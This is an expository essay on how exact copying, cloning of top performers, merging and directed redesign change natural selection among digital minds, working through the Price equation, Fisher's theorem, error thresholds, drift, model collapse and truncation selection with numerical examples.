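# How Perfect Copying and Designed Variation Change Selection Among Digital Minds

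## What natural selection needs, and how software minds differ from organisms

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, distinguishes two kinds. An upload is a human mind moved from a brain into software; nobody has made one yet. An artificial general intelligence is a mind that engineers build on computer-science principles, and its psychology may barely resemble a human's.

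A digital mind is a file. Its owner can copy it without error, run a thousand copies of the best version, blend two versions, move a component from one to another, or redesign the whole thing. Few of these things are possible with organisms, which biologists had in mind when they worked out the theory of natural selection, so the familiar results may not hold for digital minds. Minds that compete for hardware and customers might end up as a clonal monoculture, a population in which nearly all members are copies of one design. Alternatively, the ability to copy and modify minds might make variety easy to produce and store.

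The economist Robin Hanson raised the issue early, arguing in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that fast and cheap replication could make the Darwinian evolution of human values a strong force again. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) described an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", in which all the copies of one scanned person form a "clan". Sotala's survey listed copying alongside other digital advantages, such as transferring skills and testing modified copies. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), applied the argument to companies whose workers and managers are all AIs that the company could copy, merge and breed from. He was 25% confident that this picture is roughly right.

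### Variation, heredity and fitness

Suppose ten programs answer customers' questions on a cluster with room for exactly ten. Five are of type A and answer 4 questions a minute, three are of type B and answer 6, and two are of type C and answer 8. After each round, the operator clears the cluster and refills it with copies, favouring the faster types. The second round begins with two As, three Bs and five Cs.

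This process is natural selection, or close to it. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known list of what natural selection needs, which Godfrey-Smith (2007) examines closely in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. The members of a population must vary. The variation must be at least partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents. And different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. The programs meet these conditions because they vary in speed, a copy of a C is as fast as the original, and each C leaves 2.5 copies on average, while each B leaves 1 and each A leaves 0.4. These averages are the types' fitness, which is the average number of copies or successors that a type leaves per round. The programs are replicators, things that leave copies of themselves and whose features affect how many. A lineage is a program together with everything that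 anyone copies or designs from it.

An operator does the choosing here, so the selection is artificial. Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. He also rejects the idea that variation has to be random. Selection can act on changes intended as improvements, although it then explains less of the result.

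He is stricter about causes. For selection to act on speed, differences in speed must help cause the differences in reproduction. If a power failure happened to wipe out the rack holding the As, the average speed of the survivors would go up, but not because slow programs are worse at leaving copies.

Fitness also has to account for time. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one daily and the other every second day. Every individual has two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. Yet after ten days, a single founder of the faster type leaves 1,024 descendants, and a founder of the slower type leaves 32. Software has no natural breeding season, and two competitors may differ mainly in how fast they copy. Fitness is therefore defined per round, where a round is a fixed stretch of time.

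### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a compact way to write down what selection does to a population. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, presented it as a treatment of selection in general, with genetics as one application. In words, the change in the average value of a trait equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, plus the average change between parent and offspring, where parents count in proportion to their fitness. In symbols:

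Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait (speed, for the ten programs) and z̄ is its population average. w is relative fitness, which is a program's fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents.

The offspring of a parent with trait z have trait z + Δz on average, and their share of the new population is proportional to the parent's relative fitness, w. The new average is therefore E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives a change of E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Since relative fitness averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

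The first term is the part due to selection. Among the ten programs, the average speed starts at 5.4 questions a minute and rises to 6.6 after the refill. Every copy is exact, so Δz is zero and the whole rise of 1.2 comes from the covariance. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that this covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. For the programs, that is 2.44 times roughly 0.49. If all ten programs answered 6 questions a minute, the variance would be zero, and selection could not change the average however heavily the operator rewarded speed.

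The second term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers everything else. If the operator compresses each copy to save memory and each loses half a question a minute, the term is −0.5 and the average rises by only 0.7. If the compression harms only the Cs, whose copies lose 2.4 each, the term is −1.2, because half of the new population descends from Cs. The average then stays at 5.4, even though a C leaves six times as many copies as an A. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case of this kind, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a trait is heritable and raises fitness but its average doesn't change. The term can also be positive. If each program rewrites its successor to be 2 questions a minute faster, transmission adds 2.0, which is more than selection adds. Because the term is weighted by fitness, even a large improvement adds nothing if the program that makes it leaves no successors.

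*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains why biologists can often ignore transmission. DNA is copied faithfully and mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, so the transmission term for genes is close to zero, except in special cases, and a steady trend in a trait points to selection. Culture is different because learners change what they learn, and tend to change it in the same direction. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five old ones, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, selection favoured simplicity because learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, there was no selection because learners picked teachers at random, but they sometimes forgot a surprising note and replaced it with a more predictable one. In the last, selection favoured complexity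 because learners sought out virtuosos with complicated songs, but they forgot even more. Songs became simpler in all three runs, and the three curves look almost the same.

An exact copy of a digital mind has a Δz of zero, which is closer to the textbook ideal than any gene. A redesigned successor may have an enormous Δz. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. So when the average AI system improves from one year to the next, we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the better systems spread or the successors were better than their parents.

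Some theorists think the equation is empty, and have compared it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but unhelpful. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, grants that the equation is a tautology but replies that a good deal of useful mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more revealing way. Gardner answers that the equation is meant to define selection, not to predict it. That seems right. The equation splits a change that has already happened into two parts. Predicting what the cluster will look like in round ten requires further assumptions about who will leave how many copies, and what those copies will be like.

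### Counting the variety that is left

When applied to speed, the equation tracks the average, which can change a lot without any loss of variety. The effective number of types measures variety separately. It is one divided by the sum of the squared population shares. The three types among the ten programs start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and 1/0.38 is about 2.6. Because the three types are not equally common, the population is only as varied as one with about 2.6 equally common types. A population of identical members has an effective number of 1.

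After the first refill, the shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average speed has risen by more than a fifth, but the effective number of types is unchanged because the As and Cs have swapped shares. In a large population with the same shares and relative advantages, a second round lowers the effective number to 1.6 and a third lowers it to 1.2.

The result depends on what counts as a type, and for digital minds there are at least three sensible choices: ancestry, internal design and behaviour. These can group the same minds differently.

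Hanson's ems can share an ancestor and still behave differently. A new em starts with exactly the memories and habits of the original, then has its own experiences. Patel likewise expects firms to turn one capable AI into many specialised versions. If ten programs descend from one ancestor but have since trained for ten different jobs, their effective number is 1 by ancestry and 10 by behaviour.

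Unrelated AIs can also come to share a piece of internal design. Sotala imagines an AI that comes across a paper describing a better version of an algorithm it uses and swaps the new one in. Two AIs with no common ancestor would then have the same algorithm if they read the same paper. Different designs can also behave identically. One program may compute the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) by calling itself repeatedly and another by running a loop, but both give the same answers.

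The claim that a population of digital minds has converged is incomplete unless it specifies whether the minds share ancestry, components or behaviour. A flaw in a shared component threatens every mind that contains it, whatever its ancestry. A customer who wants a second opinion cares about behaviour, and learns little from consulting two designs that always give the same answer.

### Five things that digital minds can do

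Five abilities set digital minds apart from the organisms for which biologists built the theory.

- Exact copying: a computer can duplicate a digital mind bit for bit, with its memories and skills, whereas even a dividing bacterium sometimes miscopies its DNA, and no animal passes on its memories by reproducing.
- Cloning the best performers: an operator can fill every free machine with copies of the top worker, whereas a champion's child gets half of the champion's genes and starts life untrained.
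- Merging: engineers can combine two or more minds into one successor that carries parts or averages of each, whereas animal parents mix only their genes in a child and cannot pool what they know.
- Sharing parts, or horizontal transfer: a digital mind can pass a component or skill to a mind that is not its descendant, whereas organisms (bacteria above all) sometimes pass genes across lineages but cannot hand over a finished skill.
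- Directed variation: a designer can make changes because they should help, whereas mutations arise whether they help or not.

The costs of raising a human and copying a digital mind also differ widely. Sotala notes that a human child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades to become productive, and he cites an American estimate of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years. Another copy of a digital mind costs as much as the hardware needed to run it.

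Each ability has a place in the Price equation. Exact copying holds Δz at zero, so the covariance accounts for all of the change. Cloning the best makes the covariance as large as the available variation allows, while directed variation acts on Δz. Merging is harder to represent because the equation requires descendants to be matched to their ancestors. Frank's version lets a descendant belong to several ancestors in fractions, so an even merger of two programs counts as half a descendant of each. When a program takes a module from an unrelated program by horizontal transfer, an analyst can count the donor as a minor ancestor or treat the module as a change between parent and offspring. The total is the same either way, but the split between selection and transmission may differ.

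### More and less Darwinian

Lewontin's list invites a yes-or-no answer: a population meets the conditions or it does not. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith replaced the checklist with a set of scales. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, reviews the scheme, in which a population's position depends on features such as these:

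- the fidelity of heredity, or how closely offspring resemble their parents
- the abundance of variation
- the degree to which members compete with one another to reproduce
- the continuity of the fitness landscape, or whether small changes to an individual make only small changes to its fitness
- the degree to which success depends on an individual's own character and not on accidents such as a lightning strike

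Populations that score well are paradigm cases and can evolve new and useful structures. Others are marginal. If fidelity is too low, for instance, copying errors undo what the previous generation achieved, a condition biologists call error catastrophe. Populations with perfect fidelity can also be marginal. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, which applies the scheme to AI, classes most computer viruses as marginal because they spread at different rates but never mutate.

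Digital minds can be copied with higher fidelity than any organism can. Their fitness landscape may be much rougher, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. How much they vary depends largely on whether someone introduces variation.

O'Connor doubts that a single score can adequately describe a property such as the smoothness of a fitness landscape. She imagines two populations, one with a moderately smooth landscape throughout and the other with a landscape that is half flat and half jagged. An average gives both the same score, though they would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith defends the scales as a heuristic and says that high, middling and low may be as precise as they get. O'Connor replies that coarser scores do not help, because it is unclear which of her two populations should count as "high". Her worry also applies to fidelity in digital minds. A mind that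 leaves exact copies half of the time and radically redesigned successors the other half would get a middling score, even though none of its offspring would resemble it to a middling degree.

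## Copying without error

When every successor is an exact copy, the transmission term of the Price equation is zero, so selection accounts for all of the change in a trait's average value. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the main result about this case in 1930, long before anyone could build such a population, and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

Harris derives the theorem by taking fitness itself as the trait. Write f for a type's fitness and f̄ for the population's mean fitness. Relative fitness is f/f̄, so the selection term is the covariance of f/f̄ with f. Since f̄ is the same for every member, it comes out as a divisor, and the covariance of f with itself is simply its variance:

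Δf̄ = Cov(f/f̄, f) = Var(f)/f̄

Each round, mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stops rising when the variance reaches zero, which in a large population happens when only the fittest original type is left, or several types if they tie for fittest. This result assumes that each type's fitness stays constant, however common the type becomes.

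### Ten types become one

A hypothetical large cluster runs ten types of program in equal numbers. The least fit type leaves 1.00 copies per round, the next 1.01, and so on up to 1.09. The operator deletes surplus programs at random to keep the total constant.

| Round | Share of the best type | Mean fitness | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.045 | 10 |
| 100 | 60% | 1.084 | 2.3 |
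| 200 | 84% | 1.088 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.090 | 1.02 |

The variance of fitness starts at 0.000825, so the first round raises mean fitness by 0.000825/1.045, or about 0.0008. By round 100, the rise per round is an eighth of that because most of the variance is gone.

The best type outgrows the second best by less than 1% a round, so the ratio of their populations takes about 75 rounds to double. Even such small differences in fitness lead to a clonal monoculture, and how soon depends on the length of a round. Five hundred rounds would take 12,500 years if each lasted a human generation of 25 years, but only about three weeks if the operator refills the cluster every hour.

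### When copies go wrong

Organisms miscopy their genes, and if they do so often enough, Fisher's result fails. The chemist Manfred Eigen found in 1971 that a slight increase in the error rate can make a population lose its fittest type. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) reduces his theory to two types. The fitter type leaves w₁ offspring, but errors turn a fraction μ₁ of them into the less fit type. The less fit type leaves w₂ offspring, and errors kill a fraction μ₂ of them. The long-run outcome depends on the number of correct copies that each type leaves, w(1 − μ), which Bull and colleagues call its replacement rate.

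In one plotted case, the fitter type leaves 3 offspring and the other leaves 2, but errors spoil the fitter type's offspring twice as often. If errors spoil 20% of the fitter type's offspring and 10% of the other's, the replacement rates are 2.4 and 1.8, and the fitter type persists. If errors spoil 60% and 30%, the rates are 1.2 and 1.4, and the fitter type disappears. The error threshold is the point where the rates are equal, at 50% and 25%. The population can survive beyond this threshold, and goes extinct only if no type can leave at least one correct copy of itself.

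Below the threshold, the fitter type never makes up the whole population, because it keeps producing miscopied offspring. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster called the leading type and its mutants a quasispecies. Close to the threshold, the leading type may be a tiny minority of its quasispecies. With an error rate of zero, the population consists only of the fittest type, as *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology* describes. Copying errors are therefore a source of variants, mostly inferior ones, that exact copiers lack.

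Long blueprints need more accurate copying than short ones. If each digit is copied correctly with probability q, a blueprint of ν digits is copied correctly with probability q^ν. If the leading type multiplies at rate Aₘ and its mutants at rate Aₖ, *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) puts the threshold where Aₘq^ν equals Aₖ, which gives a minimum accuracy of (Aₖ/Aₘ)^(1/ν) per digit. A leading type that multiplies five times as fast as its mutants needs at least 92.3% accuracy per digit if its blueprint has 20 digits, but 99.92% if it has 2,000.

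A digital mind might occupy a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and be only 1% fitter than its rivals. It loses that advantage if errors spoil more than about 1% of its copies, which works out at one harmful error in 800 trillion bits. (Harmless errors don't count, and many changes to a large neural network probably are harmless.)

Copying errors also change which designs win. At high error rates, a slow replicator that tolerates mistakes can displace a fast one that does not, an effect known as survival of the flattest. Caltech explained the name with a landscape in which height stands for replication rate. The fast replicators sit on a high, narrow peak, where almost any error leads steeply down, while the slow ones sit on a lower, broader peak, where most errors make little difference. Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang and colleagues tested the idea in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation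 rates* (2001), using small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. The results confirmed that selection favours the group of related mutants with the highest average replication rate, which need not be the group containing the fastest replicator.

Tejero and colleagues think that crossing the error threshold is a case of survival of the flattest. On both sides of the threshold, selection favours whichever type leaves more correct copies, and crossing it changes only which type that is. They think it is wrong to describe the threshold, as people often do, as the point at which mutation overpowers selection.

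If copying errors favor designs that can tolerate them, exact copying removes that advantage. Without errors, a type's replacement rate equals its fitness, so a type that leaves 3 offspring always beats one that leaves 2. A program that would crash if one character were wrong competes on equal terms with one that could tolerate a thousand wrong characters. Selection among exact copiers can therefore settle on designs that would be far too fragile for an organism.

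### Losing types by accident

Fisher's theorem predicts no change when all types are equally fit, but types can still vanish by chance. Suppose a cluster has ten slots and runs one program of each of ten equally fit types. For each slot, the operator picks one of the ten programs at random and refills the slot with a copy of it. Some types get two or three slots and others get none.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses the same process in text that AI systems write and later systems learn from. A type with frequency p has a (1 − p)^M chance of being missing from a batch of M random draws. For the ten programs, that chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the first refill eliminates about 3.5 types on average. Every program is equally likely to be drawn, so each type's expected share stays the same. But a type that falls to zero cannot come back, so the losses accumulate.

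Biologists call this random loss genetic drift and usually describe it with the Wright–Fisher model. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) states the model's main prediction, that in a finite population without selection or mutation, one variant eventually replaces all the others. Since each variant's expected share never changes, a variant that starts with 10% of the population has a 10% chance of being the survivor.

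Large populations lose variety much more slowly. One measure of variety is the probability that two members picked at random belong to different types, which equals 1 minus the sum of the types' squared shares. With n slots, this probability shrinks on average by a factor of (1 − 1/n) per round, so it halves in about seven rounds with ten slots and in about 700 rounds with a thousand. Gilestro (2026) checks this formula by simulation in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*.

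Types are lost because chance determines which programs get copied, and an operator can prevent this. If the operator copies each program exactly once in each generation, every type keeps its share indefinitely. Animals can't ensure that each parent leaves exactly one offspring, but an operator can do the equivalent for software with a loop over a list of files. The operator has to do this deliberately, though. If a cluster shuts down whichever machines happen to be idle, the programs that survive are more or less random, and types will disappear unless somebody has kept the files.

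### Yudkowsky's argument that exact copiers barely evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that some competing replicators hardly evolve at all. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely because limited resources, together with competitors who can pass on their characteristics, always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure they create. The Price equation quantifies this pressure, which can be very small.

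Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new ones, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. After a few generations the resemblance is gone, along with anything selection had achieved. Genes are copied far more accurately. Yudkowsky says DNA lasts long enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations, after which a second gene that depends on the first can begin to spread. He thinks complex organs can arise only through long sequences of such steps.

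Self-copying nanodevices, which are machines of molecular size, have the opposite problem, because their copies may be too accurate. Yudkowsky takes up a suggestion from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt each device's building instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the entire decrypted blueprint. A damaged blueprint then produces garbage instead of a slightly different device. An assembly error might still produce an odd device, but it would carry and pass on a perfect copy of the original instructions, so its offspring would be normal.

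Yudkowsky allows for one exception, assembly errors that reproduce themselves, which he calls prions. A robot arm that misses a certain carbon atom might build another arm that misses the same atom. He imagines such an error letting a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The improved devices would still need over 3,000 years to double in number relative to the others.

The devices would run out of room long before then. At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single device would have more descendants than the Earth has atoms after 170 doublings, or about two days. Once the material is used up, new devices can appear only where old ones are destroyed, and selection cannot continue without them. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations require substantial variation in the replicators' characteristics and in how much they reproduce, in addition to replication and competition.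 The characteristics must remain correlated with reproduction and be copied faithfully over many generations, and much of the population must be replaced often.

Several readers objected in the comments. One doubted that anyone would keep the encryption, since a device that must constantly decrypt its own blueprint and cannot adapt to new surroundings is at a disadvantage against a device without these burdens. Another asked why a checksum, a short code that reveals whether data has changed, wouldn't do the job with fewer resources. The suggested answer was that damage could disable the check and leave a working mutant, whereas a device with a damaged decryption routine cannot build anything.

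A different reader accepted the conditions for complex adaptations but pointed out that evolution can have large effects without producing them. Suppose someone builds nanodevices that replicate until a separate circuit stops them, and a mutation leaves one device's offspring without a working circuit. Those offspring keep multiplying after all the others have stopped. This involves only a single step of selection and no complex adaptation, but it could be a disaster. The reader's other example, from Hanson, was a race to colonise space in which a very rare type of coloniser, willing to burn up shared resources, comes to dominate the frontier.

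### Convergence without adaptation

Both arguments hold in the ten-type example. Exact copying never creates an eleventh type. Mean fitness can rise from 1.045 to 1.09, about 4%, and further competition can't raise it any more. Yudkowsky is right on this point. But selection still turns a population of ten equally common types into a near-monoculture, using only standing variation, the differences that existed before selection began.

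Encrypting blueprints would prevent mutation but would not slow selection among them. If a manufacturer encrypts ten different blueprints, the best still displaces the other nine. A program that starts as one in a million and leaves 9% more copies per round than each of its rivals needs only 160 rounds to make up half of the population and 214 to make up 99%. Biologists call such a rise from rare to nearly universal a selective sweep.

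Digital minds are also better placed than nanodevices to meet Yudkowsky's other conditions. Minds from competing developers are likely to differ by more than one part in a hundred million. Births can also continue after the hardware is full, because an operator can delete programs and refill their slots as often as it likes. Exact copying cannot supply new designs, but accurate copying helps to keep good ones that come from elsewhere. Harris's proof that fitness rises to its highest reachable level relies on every AI having some chance of leaving a locked copy, which only ever produces exact copies of itself.

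### Error correction and fixed designs

Computer hardware makes mistakes. For example, a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain why this need not matter. They examine whether an institution run by AI could keep the same goals for an extremely long time, which requires the files recording those goals to stay unchanged.

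The simplest way to correct errors is to store every bit several times and take the majority value. As the number of copies increases, the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially. More efficient codes can make errors in storage and transmission as rare as desired while using only a modest, constant multiple of the space. Computation can be protected in the same way. Several machines perform each step, and the most common result goes into the next step. These methods work only if the data is digital, as it is in almost all current AI systems, and if errors occur independently. A meteor that destroys the computer would damage every bit at once, so the institution also needs copies in distant places.

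In a comment, Finnveden estimated how reliably computers could preserve data, starting from an error rate for ordinary memory of about 15 flipped bits per trillion per day. At that rate, an unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. If the computer stores each bit three times and resets all three to the majority once a day, an error persists only when two of the three flip on the same day. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) would still accumulate about a million errors over a billion years. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error. Keeping five such stores in different parts of the world, to guard against accidents, would require 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte of data. The calculation holds only if somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out drives.

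Storing everything 25 times over would be impractical for a competitor, but it could easily protect a few master files this way. It also doesn't need the files to last a billion years. The terabyte mind with a 1% advantage stays clear of the error threshold as long as errors spoil fewer than about one copy in a hundred, and keeping errors that rare would take far less redundancy than Finnveden's.

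Error correction can preserve a design exactly without ensuring that it stays in use. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution dominant enough to forbid rival systems. Without such an institution, a perfectly preserved design can still lose its hardware to a better one. Formation Research, which studies how to prevent undesirable lock-in, proposes weakening a fixed system's hold by deliberately adding errors, such as random noise in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It concedes that the noise would usually make the system perform worse. Most of Eigen's mutants were also inferior.

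### Copies that learn

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It does not prevent changes that result from correct processing, as Forethought's report points out. An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits, so identical copies diverge over time, as Hanson's ems do.

To limit this, the report suggests that an institution could frequently reset its AIs to an earlier version, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or give the same facts to several copies in different orders and compare their judgments. But an AI that is constantly reset cannot act competently, so an owner who wants identical minds has to accept less capable ones, which competitors may be unwilling to do.

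Even without learning, two copies may behave differently. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites work on language-model runs that were meant to match but did not. The computer had processed the requests in different batches, which changed how it added up long lists of numbers and therefore how it rounded them.

Selection can act on what the copies have learned only if the operator passes it on by copying a working mind. An operator who always copies the original file loses what the working copies learned, much as the encrypted blueprint excludes accidents of assembly. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that organisms inherit what their parents acquired in life. Biologists rejected the idea, but as Gilestro notes, this kind of inheritance is trivial for a mind stored as a file of weights.

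Gilestro ran three lineages of a small language model for six generations. Each child started from its parent's trained weights, learned one new skill, such as answering science questions, and trained on 150 examples of older skills so that it would not forget them. It then passed on the resulting weights. When the lineages were kept separate, final accuracy averaged about 80% across the six skills, and accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 85% to 88%. Exact copying of this kind can make a population more varied, because each lineage passes on what it has learned without loss.

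### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer who cannot get a model's file can still imitate the model by training a new one on its outputs, but this kind of copying loses information. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described how the range of outputs narrows when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, with the rarest outputs disappearing first. They called this model collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises later analyses, which argued that the severity of the collapse depends on strong assumptions and that it may be milder in realistic conditions.

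The cause is chance, as when programs disappear from a randomly refilled cluster. A finite sample of a model's outputs leaves out some of what the model can do, so a successor trained on that sample never learns the missing part. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk in which every generation takes a step away from the original. The steps shrink as the samples grow, but the new model would match the old one exactly only if the sample were infinite. This process reduces the range of things that a single mind knows and does, so a population could lose that variety even if every lineage survived.

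In Gilestro's simplest model, the loss follows the Wright–Fisher formula exactly, with the training examples as the population. Among real networks, the text-like sequence generators he tested collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. It began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after 15 generations of training on its own output, it produced only one kind.

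Liu and Han traced some of the fastest collapses in language models to the reuse of random seeds. A program that generates text picks each word partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. In the software they studied, giving one seed to a whole batch of requests gives every request the same draws, so the draws favor the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training makes those words more probable, and if the next generation uses the same seed, the draws favor them again and their advantage grows. When one small model was trained on its own text for three generations with a repeated seed, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15%. When the seed changed each generation, the share ended at 95%. With a separate seed for every request, five of the eight models in the study drifted only slowly. The other three became incoherent,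 although their scores for variety stayed high.

Lossy copying is usually a slow process, and developers can counteract it. Work reviewed in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) found that fresh real data stabilises the process and keeping old data in the training set prevents complete collapse. When Gilestro made about 10% of each generation's training data real, the image generator kept all 30 kinds of digit.

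In his simplest model, the variety that survives depends on how many real examples each generation is trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the training data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the original variety and ten preserve 95%, even if the model's own outputs vastly outnumber them. But those figures measure overall variety, and rare abilities contribute very little to it. If an ability appears in one of every 10,000 real examples, even 10,000 fresh examples per generation have only a 63% chance of including it, while copying the file preserves the ability every time.

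## Copying the best performers

In the examples so far, better types left slightly more copies than worse ones and often needed hundreds of rounds to take over. Software allows a much harsher rule called truncation selection, in which an operator ranks all the minds, copies those above a cut-off and deletes the rest.

### How the rule sets the speed

If one newcomer in a cluster of N minds leaves 1 + s copies for every copy a rival leaves, the ratio of newcomers to rivals grows by a factor of 1 + s each round. The ratio starts at about 1/N and reaches about N when one rival remains, so it has to grow by a factor of about N², which takes about 2 ln N / ln(1 + s) rounds. With a 3% advantage and a million minds, that is about 935 rounds.

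Among organisms, most such newcomers never get that far. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model population in which one individual at a time dies and another's offspring takes its place. A single newcomer with advantage s founds a surviving line with a probability of about s/(1 + s), which is just under 3% for an advantage of 3%. The other lines die out by chance, mostly while still rare. Those that survive have usually had a lucky start, as if they had begun with about 1/s members (33 here) instead of one. Chance also eliminates the last 33 or so rivals. A successful sweep through a population of size N therefore takes closer to 2 ln(sN)/s rounds, or about 690. An operator can remove most of the risk of early loss by copying a promising newcomer several times before it can die out.

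Now suppose the operator keeps only the top tenth of the million minds and makes ten copies of each. The best mind has 10 copies after one round, 100 after two and 1,000,000 after six. If all the minds differed at the start, the effective number of types falls tenfold every round, from a million to one after six rounds. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give ln λ / ln(λ/μ) as the number of rounds the best mind takes to fill the population when μ of λ minds survive each cut. This number does not depend on the size of the best mind's advantage, so a mind that is slightly better than the rest spreads as fast as one that is ten times better.

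Tournaments work in a similar way. The operator draws k minds at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full. The engineers Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how long the best member then needs to take over. Let Q be the share of minds that are worse than the best. A worse mind can win a tournament only if all k entrants are worse, so after one round the share is Q^k. Starting with one best mind among n, the takeover time is roughly

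t = [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln k

For a million minds, this gives 24 rounds with tournaments of two and 7 with tournaments of ten.

| Rule, with one best mind among a million | Rounds to take over |
|---|---|
| Copies in proportion to score, scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 13.8 million |
| Best mind leaves 3% more copies than any rival | 935 |
| Tournaments of two | 24 |
| Tournaments of ten | 7 |
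| Top tenth, ten copies each | 6 |

The first row also comes from Goldberg and Deb, who found that copying in proportion to score takes about n ln n rounds when scores are evenly spread. The weak minds disappear early, and then nearly everyone left scores above 0.99, so the best mind has almost no advantage over the others. Fisher's theorem predicts this slowdown as the variance in fitness approaches zero. Ranking prevents it because the top tenth of the minds leave ten copies each and the others leave none, however close the scores are. This gives a variance in fitness of 9, compared with 0.000825 at the start of the earlier example of ten types.

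### Premature convergence

These takeover times assume that the best mind is already in the population. Genetic algorithms are programs that breed solutions to a problem by selecting, mixing and mutating candidates. Engineers who use them usually hope to produce a better solution than any they started with, but the population often becomes uniform before that happens, a failure known as premature convergence.

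Goldberg and Deb explain how good components get lost. Suppose a candidate solution has twenty parts, and one version of part 7 is slightly better than the alternatives. If that version occurs only in candidates that are weak elsewhere, harsh selection eliminates it along with them. A poor version can spread because the winning candidate contains it. Mutation then has to produce the better version again. If several parts must be right at the same time, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of parts.

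One of Goldberg and Deb's examples is Genitor, a genetic algorithm by the computer scientist Darrell Whitley that always replaces the worst candidate in the population. In its harshest version, the number of copies of the best type grows by a factor of about 7.4 per generation while that type is rare. They speculate that Whitley tried very large populations and several populations at once because of premature convergence.

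Biologists call a related effect genetic hitchhiking. When a favoured gene spreads through a population, neighbouring genes on the chromosome spread with it, whether or not they are useful. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (Eriksson, Fernström and colleagues, 2007) describes how sexual reproduction limits this effect by shuffling genes, so that those far from the favoured one can separate from it and keep their variety. Copying a whole mind keeps all its traits together, so if the best programmer in a cluster happens to be mediocre at explaining its work, every mind in the cluster will have the same weakness six rounds later.

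Gentle selection is only a partial remedy, because drift can still make the population uniform (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025, *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*). The amount of drift depends on how the program draws parents. A popular method spins a weighted roulette wheel once for each place in the next generation, so a candidate that should get 1.3 copies on average could get none or fill every place. Another method spins the wheel once and picks the winners at evenly spaced points around it, so the same candidate always gets one or two copies.

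### Population-based training

The AI company DeepMind applied this kind of selection to neural networks while they were still learning. Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the network. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, trained 10 to 80 networks side by side and compared them at intervals. In one version, each network in the bottom fifth received the weights and settings of a randomly chosen network from the top fifth. The program then multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continued.

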